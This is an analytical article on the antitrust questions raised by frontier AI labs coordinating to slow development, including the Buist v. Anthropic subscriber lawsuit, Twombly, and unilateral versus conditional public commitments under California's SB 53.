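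On September 15, FTC chair Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for regulation (Godoy, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, 2026). He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Dave Karpf, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), agreed with Amodei that an unregulated race leads to the worst outcomes, but asked whether the industry should police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public.

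Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, going beyond the narrow waiver Amodei had described. The administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep smaller rivals out.

The charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. A slowdown by the four leaders alone would give smaller companies and Chinese labs time to catch up. Expensive safety rules that applied to everyone would protect the leaders better, so Ferguson had reason to be more suspicious of the requests for an exemption and for rules together than of the exemption alone. The administration supported some cooperation between rivals, having promised in April to help companies coordinate against distillation.

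### Buist v. Anthropic

On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, making subscriptions less valuable. They want triple damages and an order stopping the alleged agreement.

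*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a complaint built almost entirely from public statements, with no leaked documents or confidential witnesses. The subscribers who sued say the companies made their deal "in public", with Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. They treat the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the coordination was legally risky, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as evidence of intent. They do not claim the safety concerns are fake. They also do not object to the companies asking Congress for rules or an exemption, according to *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (Associated Press, 2026). Their lead lawyer argues that private agreements between profit-seeking companies are a dangerous way to control AI.

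The companies had not commented the day after the filing, but their strongest arguments are fairly clear. Amodei committed only Anthropic to the first step and said that parts of the second would need government support. Altman welcomed a "federal framework", and in his reply, as the press quoted it, he named no model, date or speed. American law generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for rules. Parallel behaviour alone does not prove an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), subscribers accused regional phone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories, and the Supreme Court held that similar conduct and a bare claim of conspiracy did not justify a trial. Subscribers who claim damages must also show a loss, which would be difficult six days after an essay was published.

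The subscribers have more to support their claim than the plaintiffs in *Twombly* did. Lehane's statement points to private contacts as well as public ones, though it leaves unclear whether the labs discussed their pace or only safety tests. Amodei also wrote that pacing would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He may have meant that no lab would lose customers for being careful, but a plaintiff could read it as a promise that every lab would keep its market share.

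The press does not appear to have reported any ruling since September. The first important ruling will probably be about whether the public statements are enough for the case to continue. If a judge lets it continue, the subscribers' lawyers can demand the companies' internal messages, which would show whether the essay began the coordination or described talks already under way.

### Announcing plans in public

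A public announcement creates common knowledge, which a private warning may fail to do, so labs have strategic as well as legal reasons to state their plans openly. But making an agreement in public does not make it lawful. Whether a lab speaks publicly matters less than whether it commits only itself or asks for something in return.

Suppose Alder announces that it will not release a model until outside evaluators have approved it. That is a unilateral plan, and Birch can respond as it likes. If Alder instead says that it will hold its next model for 60 days provided Birch does the same, the statement resembles an offer, and Birch's "we agree" resembles an acceptance. Anthropic came close to this shortly before Felstead's June 2026 article, when it published an essay saying it would expect to slow or pause if other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner". OpenAI's charter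 raises a similar question because it promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, another careful project that comes close to building human-level AI first. Felstead argues that OpenAI could lawfully stop competing on its own, but that assisting a competitor would presumably require the competitor's consent.

Rival labs would find the conditional statement more useful, because they could learn from it what would change Alder's behaviour, but it is also legally riskier. Vague statements are safer, but the vagueness of September's replies makes them poor guidance for anyone deciding how long to test a model.

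Amodei seems to have moved towards approaches with less antitrust risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposes legislation on risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and the speed of development, and lists steps that Anthropic has taken "voluntarily and unilaterally". In Felstead's analysis, both legislation and unilateral action largely avoid the antitrust problem. Amodei adds that a White House accord has since recommended steps similar to Anthropic's first one for the whole industry. He also welcomes White House steps towards an incident hotline with China, which could partly make up for China's absence from the Paris Call.

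He argues that labs already influence one another without agreements. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies soon take more interest in the practice. This is mutual adjustment in Lindblom's sense, and labs don't need a waiver for it. However, the evidence is one chief executive's recollection, and a practice that attracts recruits is easier to copy than a delay that loses customers. In 2023 tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking labs to pause large training runs for six months, and no lab paused. Felstead attributes this to each lab doubting that the others would follow.

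A unilateral promise is also easy to withdraw, and several labs have weakened their pledges to pause. Third-party evaluators working inside each lab under separate contracts could at least tell the public whether that lab was keeping its promise, as long as one lab's result did not automatically stop another's work.

California's SB 53 offers a way to make such a promise more binding without involving a rival. If Alder wrote its rule about outside evaluators into its published safety framework, breaking the rule would violate state law. The penalty would be small, and might tempt Alder to word the rule vaguely. Still, Birch could read the promise and take it into account in its own plans, and Alder would have a legal duty only to the state.
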